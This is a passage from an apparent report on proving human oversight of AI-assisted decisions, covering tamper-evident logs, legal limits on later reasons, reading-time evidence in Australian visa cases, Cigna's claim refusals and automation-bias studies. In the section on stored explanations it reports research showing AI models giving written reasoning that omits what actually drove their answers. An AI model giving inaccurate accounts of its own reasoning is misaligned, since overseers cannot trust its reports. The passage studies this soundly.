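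A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence than a log-in because it ties the caseworker's key to a specific text. But her signature on the refusal letter is no evidence that she looked at the payslips, which are separate files. And if the office keeps everyone's keys on a server that signs whenever a logged-in user clicks "approve", the signature is no better evidence of who clicked than the log-in was.

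If six people share one account, such as "benefits-team", the log can't show which of them made a decision. A rota may narrow the candidates, and the entry is still some evidence that a person acted. But the name on the refusal letter must have come from somewhere else. Perhaps the software automatically filled in the name of whoever had the claim in their queue.

Bulk approval can also make the record misleading. If a caseworker ticks forty recommendations and presses one button, the software writes forty log entries, each with her name. A claimant who obtains only his own file sees what looks like an individual approval. The office can prevent this by logging the batch number and size in each entry. But a batch doesn't prove that she approved the claims without reading them, because she may have read all forty in the morning and released them together after lunch.

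Software can also record an approval under a person's name. For example, a rule may approve any recommendation that nobody has objected to within 48 hours and enter the assigned caseworker as the approver, or an AI agent may work through her account. The log entry can look identical to one she made herself. Sharma and Shah point out that conventional logs may record every action and still leave no way to reconstruct which ones were taken under a particular delegation. They propose labeling each action with identifiers for its delegation and the parent delegation. The proposal is untested, but any office can adopt a simpler version by giving each automated process its own account and never letting it enter a human approver's name.

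### When someone made the record

The time in a log normally comes from a clock on a machine that the institution controls. An administrator may be able to set the clock back, or simply edit the entry. A trusted timestamp brings in an outside clock:

1. The office computes a digest of the caseworker's note. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing one comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest.
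2. The office sends the digest, but not the note, to an outside timestamp authority.
3. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the signed result.
4. Years later, an investigator recomputes the digest of the note, compares it with the signed one, and checks the authority's signature.

If everything matches, the note existed in exactly this form by the stated time. The note could be older than the timestamp, and it could be false. An office could also timestamp two contradictory notes on the same afternoon and later produce the more convenient one.

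A hash-chained log makes that kind of selection harder, because it links the entries in order. Each entry stores a digest of its own content together with the previous entry's digest. If H is the digest function and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three digests, then:

d₁ = H(entry 1)
d₂ = H(entry 2 + d₁)
d₃ = H(entry 3 + d₂)

Suppose the housing log contains these three entries, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

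| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:31, user 4471 opened the claim | none | 8c1f |
| 2 | 14:32, user 4471 approved the refusal | 8c1f | 27ab |
| 3 | 14:33, system sent the refusal letter | 27ab | e94d |

After the claimant complains, an administrator changes 14:31 to 14:01 to make a one-minute review look like half an hour. An auditor who recomputes the digest of entry 1 now gets b052, but entry 2 still contains 8c1f, so the chain is broken. If the administrator also writes b052 into entry 2, the digest of entry 2 changes to, say, 61d0, which doesn't match the 27ab in entry 3. To hide the edit, he has to recompute every later digest, and the chain then ends in 3f7e instead of e94d.

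An administrator who controls the log can alter an entry and recompute the digests that follow it in a fraction of a second, leaving a consistent chain. The change is detectable only if someone outside his reach holds the old final digest. An office can arrange this by sending its latest digest every night to an external auditor or a timestamp authority. This also exposes the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

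When the digest is lodged nightly, somebody could still rewrite the afternoon's entries before it goes out. This matters little for most disputes, because the claimant usually hasn't received the letter by midnight, so nobody yet has a challenge to prepare for. A monthly digest would be much less useful, since many complaints would arrive before it was lodged.

Neither technique helps with a false entry made on time. If the caseworker ticks "payslips checked" at 14:31 without opening them, the chain preserves the false tick just as it would a true one. A chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, such as a supervisor's phone call telling her to clear the queue by three o'clock.

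### Whether the AI side of the case can be rebuilt

Offices usually keep the outcome of a case and often lose what the AI system contributed to it. To reconstruct that contribution, an investigator needs the following as they stood at the time:

| What to keep | Why the current version won't do |
|---|---|
| The inputs that the system received | Staff correct and add to the live case file |
| The model version | Suppliers update and withdraw models, sometimes without changing the product's name |
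| The prompt and any documents the system looked up, for a tool that writes text | Staff edit prompt templates, and document collections change |
| The threshold or rule that turned a score into a recommendation | Managers may move thresholds when the workload changes |
| The output as displayed | The database may hold "0.62" where the screen showed a red "high risk" banner |

The ICO's *Documentation*, a guidance page on explaining AI-assisted decisions, covers part of this list. It suggests that organisations record each model update and what changed, so that they can explain a decision by reference to the version used. It also suggests documenting how the system presents results to staff, including any error rates and uncertainty measures. The page still cites the old Article 22, and the ICO leaves organisations to judge which suggestions they need. Most of the suggestions concern the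 system as a whole, so each case file also needs the version number that applied to it. An institution that buys its tool may have to get that number from the supplier.

A small change can mislead an investigator. Suppose the tool scored the housing claim 0.62 in March, above the office's 0.60 threshold for recommending refusal, and the caseworker refused the claim. In May the office raised the threshold to 0.65. An investigator who runs the claim through the tool in June will get no recommendation to refuse. Unless she knows about the change, she will count the refusal as an override, even though the caseworker followed the tool's recommendation. Retraining the model or adding a payslip that arrived in April could cause the same mistake.

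If the office kept the old model, inputs and settings, a rerun of a simple scoring model is good evidence of the original score, because the same inputs should give the same result. Tools that write text are less predictable because they usually choose words partly at random, and small numerical differences between runs can alter the text even with the randomness turned off. A rerun may therefore produce a different draft from the one the caseworker saw. Saving the original output is much safer and takes up very little space.

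Many tools also store an explanation with each output, but it may not accurately record how the output arose. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports a related test on two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

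A second study from the company, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

All three models are now old and were tested on exam questions and sums, not benefit claims. Newer models may give more accurate explanations, but an office can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is accurate. If the housing tool stored "undeclared income in March", this is good evidence of what the tool produced but weak evidence of why it recommended refusal. The recommendation might have depended on the claimant's postcode. An investigator who has the saved version can check by changing only the postcode and running the claim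 again, much as Chen and colleagues compared answers with and without a hint.

### Whether the record can answer the legal question

A record can be authentic, correctly dated and complete in what it covers, but still not settle what a court has to decide. Janssen defines this problem formally. Let D be a yes-or-no finding of fact, such as "the caseworker could have stopped this refusal", and let E be the record. E answers D if a single procedure f, applied to E, gives the correct answer in every case that D covers. No such procedure exists if two cases can produce the same record but have different correct answers.

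Suppose that on Monday a housing system holds each refusal until 17:00 and lets the caseworker withdraw it before then. On Tuesday, after a software update, it sends each refusal as soon as she approves it. The system records "approved, user 4471, 14:32" on both days. Even an expert can't tell from this entry whether she had time to change her mind.

Janssen's criterion therefore requires both a label for the legal category, which the report calls a typing, and the relation the answer depends on. The report argues that both are needed. Without the typing, a log might record that a file left the building but not that it contained protected data. Without the relation, a log might record that a manager delegated authority and that a caseworker used it, but not whether the manager had withdrawn it the week before.

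Janssen's worked legal example is the EU AI Act. A bare log may satisfy part of the Act's logging duty in Article 12, but without the typing and the relation it can't serve as evidence that the effective human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular format. A well-structured record also wouldn't fulfil the oversight duty by itself, since it is only one input to showing compliance.

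Janssen repeatedly states that the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Even a correctly labelled record can be incomplete or selectively kept, and the reviewer it describes may have been incompetent. According to the report, the criterion makes a record legible but does not make it truthful. It also covers only information that passes through systems able to record it. If a caseworker reads a figure on one screen and types it into another, for example, there may be no record linking the two.

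The claim of necessity is close to true by definition, since the constructed cases assume a log without certain facts and then show that nobody can recover those facts from it. The report concedes that the criterion would be trivial if the logs in actual use already had both features. The planned experiment would test this by giving one panel of experts plain action logs, a second panel logs with links between events, and a third panel logs with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations between events, the criterion would be false or trivial.

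Even without results, the criterion is useful for designing a log. An office can start from the finding it may have to prove and work backwards to the fields it needs, such as when a refusal became final. It might never think to log that time if it started from the software's default settings.

### When an institution may explain itself later

An institution with inadequate records will usually want to fill the gaps with a witness statement. Courts in the United States and England restrict this when they review public bodies' decisions, although for somewhat different reasons.

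The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus 4% interest. It found no dishonesty and relied on principles it believed courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Court held that courts had established no such rule. The Commission also defended the order by citing its long experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider whether that ground would have been good enough. It would judge the order only on the grounds the record showed the Commission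 had acted on.

The rule in *Chenery* departs from the normal practice on appeal, where a court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. The Court justified the rule on the ground that Congress had entrusted this judgement to the Commission, and the Commission had not yet made it. If judges supplied the missing reasoning, they would be making the decision themselves. This argument carries over easily to AI-assisted decisions. If a statute gives a decision to an official and she never exercised her judgement, a lawyer may later show that the refusal was reasonable, but that does not show that she made the decision.

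*Chenery* doesn't prevent an agency from reaching the same result again. The Commission re-examined the case, gave new reasons and made the same order, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. Under *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), an agency may either explain more fully the reasoning it had at the time or take a new decision. The Department had decided to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. Nine months later, a new Secretary of Homeland Security defended her predecessor's decision without taking a new one, and the Court rejected most of her explanation because it bore little relation to the original reasons.

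The main English authority is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, a 1995 case about emergency housing. The applicant had moved from Greece, and the council's letter refused help on the ground that its requests to Greece for corroboration had gone unanswered. During the court proceedings, an official swore that the true reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace the reasons in its letter. Lord Justice Hutchinson accepted that later evidence could repair a transcription error, restore a missing word or clarify loose language, but said its function should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

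The Court of Appeal summarised the later cases in *United Trade Action Group Ltd v TfL* (2021), a challenge by taxi drivers to street closures in London. Courts will generally not admit evidence that conflicts with records made at the time, and they are unlikely to accept a long explanation where the decision-maker originally gave almost no reasons. They are stricter still when a statute requires reasons in the decision letter itself. But the court warned judges against examining witness statements line by line, and said it would have been inclined to admit the passages that the trial judge had excluded. Some of these gave background, while others explained the decision or agreed with documents from the time. These remarks did not affect the outcome and so were not binding.

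Applied to the housing claim, these principles might work out as follows:

| What the caseworker says in court | Likely response |
|---|---|
| "The letter says March, but I meant May, as my note shows." | Accept it as the correction of a slip |
| "By 'income' I meant income before tax." | Probably accept it as clarification |
| "His savings were over the limit as well." | Probably reject it as a new reason |
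| "I ignored the AI score," when her note from the day reads "refused on AI score" | Generally reject it because it contradicts the record |

Drafts and emails from the time of a decision can be more useful than the decision-maker's later testimony, though opponents can also use them against the institution that keeps them. In the High Court's *Tiwana Construction Ltd v SSHCLG & other* (2025), a planning inspector had refused permission for ten houses without explaining why she disregarded the developer's formal promise of affordable housing. She gave her reasons in a witness statement five months later. The judge held that the statement could not supply reasons missing from the decision letter, and he wasn't sure whether she had held those reasons at the time or arrived at them with hindsight. He did check the letter against her earlier draft and her emails to a senior colleague. The draft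 had treated affordable housing as a main issue, and he found that she had deliberately sidestepped it in the final version.

These cases restrict the reasons on which a public body can rely, but they allow some later evidence about events. In *Tiwana*, the High Court looked at all the material, including the witness statement, to establish what had happened. A caseworker could similarly testify that she opened the payslips before refusing the claim. The court would then have to decide how much weight to give her memory, especially if the log doesn't show that she opened them. Private employers and insurers generally fall outside these rules, so a hiring manager may be free to offer new reasons for rejecting Ms Ortiz, although a tribunal may not believe them.

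If a housing office can't show who decided a claim, it may still be able to have another caseworker consider the claim afresh and keep proper records this time. That could give the claimant a real human decision, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had made one at 14:32.

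## Pre-decision access: what the person saw, and when

Suppose the housing office can prove that its log is genuine, correctly timed and unaltered. To establish pre-decision access, the log must also place the caseworker in front of the case material and the AI output while she could still change the outcome. A single click at 14:32 can't do that, but a fuller log might:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
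| 14:05 | User 4471 opened the claim |
| 14:06 | The AI recommendation appeared on her screen |
| 14:10 | User 4471 opened the March payslip |
| 14:25 | User 4471 saved a note |
| 14:32 | User 4471 approved the refusal |
| 17:00 | The system stopped the payments and sent the letter |

### The order of events

The last row determines whether the others are evidence of pre-decision access. If the system had sent the refusal at 14:00, the same five entries would describe someone reading a claim that the office had already refused. If the payments stop and the letter goes out at different times, the time to record is the last moment at which the caseworker could have withdrawn the refusal herself.

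The 14:06 entry is easy to overlook, but it shows that the caseworker already knew the recommendation when she opened the payslip, which bears on her independence. If the log has no such entry, the system may have acted on its score without displaying it, for example by automatically suspending payments. In that case, she couldn't have considered the score.

Log events such as "opened" prove less than their labels suggest. Some software loads every document when a user opens a case and logs them all as "opened". A 40-page medical report may produce a single event even if the caseworker never scrolled past the first page. A saved image of the screen helps because it shows whether a document such as a payslip was visible or was hidden in a closed tab below a red "high risk" banner.

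A missing "opened" entry is also ambiguous, because the caseworker may have read the document as a printout or on a colleague's screen. The office can narrow the possibilities by logging printing and downloads, but if it keeps paper files, a missing entry is only moderate evidence that she didn't read the document.

### What time data can prove

Most logs record when events happened, so an analyst has to estimate reading time from the gaps, and different methods can give different estimates from the same log. In the log above, the gaps between opening the claim, opening the payslip, saving the note and approving the refusal are 5, 15 and 7 minutes, which add up to 27. An analyst who assumes that people leave after five minutes without a click might cap each gap at five minutes, which gives 15. If she discards the longer gaps altogether, the total is 5.

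Researchers who use electronic health record logs to study doctors' working time face the same choice, and some have checked their calculations by having an observer sit with doctors and time them. A housing office could do this with a few caseworkers for a week. Even if the calculated and observed times matched well, that would mainly support conclusions about averages, because a method that overestimates the time spent on half the reviews and underestimates it on the other half can get the average right and still be badly wrong about a particular claim.

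One calculation needs no assumption about attention:

longest possible reading time = time of the decision − earliest time the material was available

The time a caseworker had a file open before deciding is an upper limit on how long she spent reading it then, so it can rule out reading but can't prove it. She can't have read a 90-page file in 40 seconds, but if it was open for 40 minutes, she may have read it closely or been away from her desk. She may also have read the file on paper the day before, or known the claimant's circumstances from an earlier claim. An investigator therefore has to look for earlier access before relying on a short time.

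### *Carrascalao*: about 700 pages in 43 minutes

Australian judges have made this calculation for decisions that involved no AI. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Mr Taulahi and Mr Carrascalao, who had both come to Australia as children, challenged the immigration minister's cancellation of their visas. The minister relied on their past involvement with motorcycle gangs and, in Mr Carrascalao's case, on his criminal record. Under the statute, only the minister personally could use this power, and he could do so without hearing from the men first.

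At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set aside his earlier cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release. Officials had expected to lose and were preparing new papers, because they would have to let the men go unless the minister cancelled the visas again that evening. Emails, a text message and phone calls fix the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:37 pm | An official emails the Carrascalao papers, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
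| 7:43 pm | She emails the Taulahi papers, about 330 pages |
| 7:49 pm | A member of the minister's staff texts: "I should have it sorted in 40 min" |
| 8:03 pm | He phones to report typing errors in the Carrascalao papers |
| 8:08 pm | The official sends a corrected version |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

The court allowed five minutes for printing and collating each set of papers, so the minister could have seen the first set at 7:42 and the second at 7:48. He then had at most 30 minutes for Mr Taulahi's case. If he spent all 30 on it, he had 13 minutes for Mr Carrascalao's case, six before the Taulahi papers arrived and seven after he signed the Taulahi decision. However he divided his time, he had at most 43 minutes for both.

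The court then considered whether the minister might already have known the material. That afternoon, an official had told colleagues that the minister should see only the final versions of the papers, and there was no evidence that anyone had ignored this. The minister had decided both cases before, and the court accepted that familiarity could count in his favour. But seven or eight months had passed, nobody gave evidence of what he remembered, and his first decisions had relied on confidential information that he didn't use the second time.

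The court also accepted that he could use his department's summaries instead of reading every page, so the case was closer than 700 pages in 43 minutes suggests. The two departmental submissions and two draft statements of reasons came to 41 pages, which he could have read in that time at about a page a minute. The court treated reading and understanding the submissions as a minimum. He also had to review the reasons carefully and decide whether he needed the attachments, which the submissions had told him to consider.

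The statements of reasons he signed made his position worse. Both said that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me", and they listed many matters that he had noted, accepted or considered. The court reasoned that forming so many separate views takes considerable time. It found that he had not engaged in the "active intellectual process" that the law required, and set aside both decisions. The court did not treat his belief that he had considered everything, even if sincere, as decisive. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

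He had signed both drafts without changing them, though that alone might not have been enough. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal in another visa case where the minister had adopted his department's draft reasons unchanged.

The judges rejected a second argument, that the minister had merely paid lip service to a letter from Mr Carrascalao's solicitor. They said their inference about the whole bundle did not extend to this small amount of material. The two findings are compatible, although Donnelly (2018), a critic of the ruling, finds it paradoxical that the court denied an active intellectual process overall and then went to some lengths to find one behind parts of the decision. A limit on total time restricts how much someone can have read, but it is only weak evidence about whether they read any one short document. A caseworker with four minutes may well have read the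 payslip in a 90-page file, even though she can't have read the whole file.

### *Chetcuti*: papers on a desk

In *Carrascalao*, the emails showed the earliest time the minister could have started reading. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) was harder because the minister might have started reading at either of two times. Mr Chetcuti had arrived in Australia at the age of two and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa in March 2017. He later agreed that the court should quash that decision, and he planned to make a new one immediately afterwards.

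At 9:16 am on 14 August 2017, a liaison officer in the minister's office emailed that the papers, about 130 pages, were on the minister's desk. At 10:14 the office learned that the court had quashed the earlier decision, and at 10:25 the minister signed the new one. He conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short to consider the papers. The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment. The dispute was therefore about whether the minister had started reading soon after 9:16 or had waited for the news from the court.

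The trial judge held that Mr Chetcuti had not proved that the minister waited to read the papers. On appeal, two of the three judges disagreed. In their view, the 9:16 email showed where the papers were but not whether the minister was at his desk. An entry in the office's document system showed that someone expected him to read them while he waited for the court order, but not that he did. At 10:14 a departmental lawyer wrote in an email that the minister was "now able to consider the submission". The decision record also stated that the minister had considered all the information provided by Mr Chetcuti or on his behalf. There was none, and the majority thought that a minister who had read the papers properly would have corrected the statement.

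The majority added that the liaison officer could probably have said when the minister started, and that he had not called her as a witness. Under the Australian rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, a court may draw an inference against a party more confidently if that party fails, without explanation, to call someone who could have given evidence about the matter. The rule can't make up for a complete lack of evidence.

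The dissenting judge thought the minister had probably started early, since he knew the order was coming. The judge gave no weight to the uncorrected sentence, which he considered formulaic. He seems right about that, because people often leave standard wording in forms they have otherwise read carefully. The majority's better argument is that the liaison officer gave no evidence, though the officer could probably have confirmed a 9:20 start if there had been one.

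Case-management software often doesn't show when a review started. An entry such as "Assigned to user 4471 at 09:16" shows only that the file was made available to the caseworker, like papers put on a desk. To prove when the review started, an office needs a record of when the caseworker opened the file.

On the day of that ruling, 2 July 2019, a different minister cancelled Mr Chetcuti's visa again. This time the decision record gave a start time, 1 pm on the previous day, and that evening an adviser confirmed by email that the minister had spent one hour on the papers. Mr Chetcuti argued that an hour was too short for more than 160 pages. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia case *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020) held that spending too little time for even a cursory performance of the task shows that a minister did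 not consider the case properly, but that spending enough time for one does not prove proper consideration. The hour alone therefore did not decide the case, so the judge examined the substance of the decision, including two uncorrected errors in the reasons, and dismissed the challenge.

In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2021), the same court dismissed Mr Chetcuti's appeal, which he had brought on other grounds.

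The following table divides the time available by the number of pages, as if each minister had read everything:

| Decision | Longest time available, as the court found | Pages | Time per page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taulahi and Carrascalao, December 2016 | 43 minutes | about 700 | under 4 seconds | Set aside |
| Chetcuti, August 2017 | 11 minutes | about 130 | about 5 seconds | Set aside |
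| Chetcuti, July 2019 | 1 hour | more than 160 | under 23 seconds | Upheld |

Few people could read a dense page closely in 23 seconds, so the judges used time only to rule out extreme cases. In all three court cases, the visa holders had to prove that the minister had not considered the papers, and *Carrascalao* required clear evidence of this. Under the GDPR, the institution must demonstrate compliance, so a missing start time would more often count against it.

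The one-hour figure is also weaker evidence than the 2016 timeline. In 2016, the staff member who texted at 7:49 was arranging delivery of a decision, not trying to prove how long the minister had read. The adviser emailed the one-hour total on the evening of 2 July 2019 because a colleague had asked for it. By then the courts had quashed two cancellations of Mr Chetcuti's visa, so the adviser almost certainly expected another challenge. His email therefore isn't a contemporaneous record in the strict sense, although the parties accepted the figure.

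### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system at the US health insurer Cigna let doctors refuse claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

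Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the refusals. The letter said his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, and it carried the name of a Cigna medical director. That director refused about 60,000 claims in one month, though the letter would have looked to van Terheyden like an individual decision.

The 1.2-second average doesn't mean that each claim got 1.2 seconds of separate attention. Former employees said that doctors signed refusals in batches, and one recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The average also doesn't rule out that a doctor opened a particular file. But one director's refusal count supports the same conclusion without relying on that average. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals in the first two months of 2022 under the director who signed Dr van Terheyden's letter. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing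 else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, which is too short to open and read a medical record, let alone compare it with Cigna's coverage policy.

The spreadsheet is persuasive partly because Cigna compiled it for its own management before the reporting began. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged in a later interview described by Managed Healthcare Executive that a dashboard logged how long doctors spent on claims and that speed affected their raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

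Former employees familiar with Cigna's system said that the doctors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created it, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the design as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was built to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx approved, so it is fair to say that the 1.2-second figure may not describe the company's reviews in general. But a patient who owes $350 after treatment has still received a refusal that supposedly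 came from a doctor. Even if the list were right about nearly every claim, that would not show what the doctors saw before they decided.

Two Cigna health plan members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

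### Material that never reaches the screen

A viewing log records only what the decision-maker opened from the material that reached her. If an AI tool picks five documents from a file of sixty and the caseworker reads all five, even a detailed log will show a complete review. An investigator needs an index of the whole file as it stood that day, marked to show which documents the tool selected, to see that she read five of sixty.

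Mr Taulahi's case shows how this happens without any AI. At 6:12 pm, about two hours before the minister's decision, his lawyer emailed arguments and letters of reference to the minister's general mailbox, which staff monitored only until 5 pm, and to a departmental address for other kinds of visa cancellation. Nobody forwarded the email until the next morning. Even a perfect recording of the minister at his desk would not have shown that these documents existed. The court knew about them from other evidence, including an official's account of when the email arrived and when staff forwarded it. The judges held that the minister had no duty to consider this unsolicited material, but he indisputably had no access to it.

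A summary also filters a file. The judges in *Carrascalao* set conditions on the use of departmental summaries, and these would suit AI summaries equally well. If a summary omits something important, that may suggest the minister didn't decide the case properly. Summarising an argument is riskier than summarising a fact, because the argument can lose its force. If the summary directs the reader to the original, the reader can't rely on the summary alone. An office can check the first two conditions later only if it keeps the summary exactly as the caseworker saw it, along with the documents the tool summarised.

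Filters can also remove whole cases from review. With PxDx, the doctors received only claims that the list had already marked for refusal, so they could not notice a claim that the system had wrongly paid. Hiring tools usually hide applicants who were wrongly rejected. For the manager who saw only the top 20 of 300 ranked applicants, even a complete viewing log would contain nothing about the other 280.

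A list of every applicant the tool screened out, with the score, the cut-off and the version of the tool that applied, and the time of the rejection, shows who never reached a human. To find out whether the tool screened out people it should have kept, the employer can have someone read a random sample of these applications without knowing how the tool ranked them. It is best to mix in a few applications from the top 20 so that the reader can't assume that the tool rejected everyone in the sample.

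A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the reader checks a random 40 of the 280 rejected applications and finds nobody who deserved an interview. If 19 of the 280 had deserved one, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The other 240 applications also remain unread, so the sample is evidence about the filter but not about any one of those applications.

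## Independent judgement: whether the person formed a view of their own

A viewing log can show that the caseworker opened the March payslip at 14:10, but not whether it affected her decision. A record helps show independent judgement only if she would rarely have left it after just glancing at the payslip and assuming that the tool had done the sums.

### Five kinds of record, strongest first

Suppose the AI output reads "Refuse: March income £2,150, limit £1,800", and the caseworker refuses the claim. The file might contain any of these records:

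| Record | How it is produced | What it supports | How someone could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view recorded before the output is shown | The software hides the output until she enters an outcome and a reason | Her view did not come from this output | Entering a quick guess, or whatever the tool usually recommends |
| Reasons citing facts absent from the output | She writes her own reasons, and the office keeps the output for comparison | She used other material | Deciding first, then picking a detail from the file |
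| An answer to contrary evidence | She names the best evidence against the outcome and explains why it did not change her mind | She considered that the outcome might be wrong | A stock phrase such as "considered but outweighed" |
| Edits to a draft | The software saves the AI draft and every later version | She read at least the parts she changed | Changing the greeting and a few adjectives |
| A tick-box statement | She clicks "I have reviewed this case independently" | She clicked the box | Clicking the box |

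A view that the caseworker recorded before seeing the AI's recommendation ranks first as evidence, because nobody has to trust her own account of her thinking. If the software hid the recommendation until 14:20 and she entered "refuse" at 14:15, the recommendation can't have caused that entry.

A reason such as "Includes £200 back pay; still £150 over the limit without it" is good evidence that the person who wrote it, or someone who told her, had read the payslip, because the tool's output did not mention back pay. But she may have started from the recommended refusal and looked for a detail to support it. Comparing her reason with the output also works only if the office kept everything the tool displayed, since she could have copied the detail from a part that was not kept.

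Suppose the claimant had attached a letter from his employer saying that his hours had been cut. A reviewer who writes "Hours cut from April; this claim is for March" has answered the best point in his favour, while "All evidence considered" could be written on any file. If the file contains no evidence against the decision, the lack of such an answer means very little.

The order of the three middle records rests on judgement rather than experiments, and a good record of a weaker kind can be better evidence than a poor record of a stronger kind. For example, if the caseworker deletes the tool's finding that the claimant hid income and explains why, that edit is better evidence than a view recorded in advance with one click.

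### Judge-first recording

An office can build the strongest record into its software. The procedure has five steps:

1. The caseworker sees the claim and its documents, but not the AI output.
2. She enters an outcome and her main reason, and the software locks the entry and adds the time.
3. The software reveals the output.
4. She makes the final decision. If it differs from her first view, she must write down what changed her mind.
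5. The software saves the first view, the output, the final decision and any reason for the change.

One of Colorado's August drafts listed a judgement recorded before the output was available among the evidence that could rebut its presumption.

When a claim can only be awarded or refused, there are four possible patterns:

| First view | AI output | Final decision | What the sequence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
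| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | She held the view before she saw the output, which probably did not change the outcome |
| Award | Refuse | Refuse | The output, or something she noticed after it appeared, changed the outcome |
| Award | Refuse | Award | She did not follow the output |
| Refuse | Refuse | Award | Something other than the recommendation changed her mind |

The first pattern distinguishes careful agreement from deference, which an ordinary log can't do. This is the procedure's main advantage, since in a working system the person will agree with the AI on most decisions.

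The second pattern is the hardest to interpret. If the caseworker's reason for changing her view is "Missed the second payslip, which puts him over the limit", the output drew her attention to evidence and she weighed it. If the reason is "System says refuse", she deferred. A caseworker who deferred could still write the first reason, so an investigator should check that the second payslip exists and puts him over the limit.

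The third pattern shows that she resisted the tool, but possibly out of stubbornness. In the last pattern, a supervisor may have phoned, or the tool's explanation may have exposed an error that she and the tool had both made.

The software also has to hide everything derived from the AI's output. If claims arrive in a queue called "likely refusals", or with an AI summary at the top, the caseworker's first view isn't independent even if the score is hidden. A caseworker who has used the tool for a year may also know what it usually recommends for a claim with back pay, in which case the tool has influenced her first view even though she formed it before seeing the output for this claim.

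The locked entry should include a reason specific to the case, because a caseworker can often agree with the tool without reading anything. If the tool recommends refusal in 80% of claims, a caseworker who locks in "refuse" every time will agree with it in 80% of them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists measured automation bias before current AI tools existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with a mostly reliable automated aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3%.

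Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A reviewer's long service is therefore only part of the evidence an employer needs to show that she judged independently.

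Training has a similar limit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

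The largest of these studies, and the closest to hiring and lending, is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

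The reviewers may still have had views of their own, since that result concerns what they failed to notice. Choices made with the fair system were less gender-biased but still reflected the participants' own biases. A reviewer's decision can therefore be discriminatory whether they exercise independent judgement or follow the tool.

### Experiments on the order of advice

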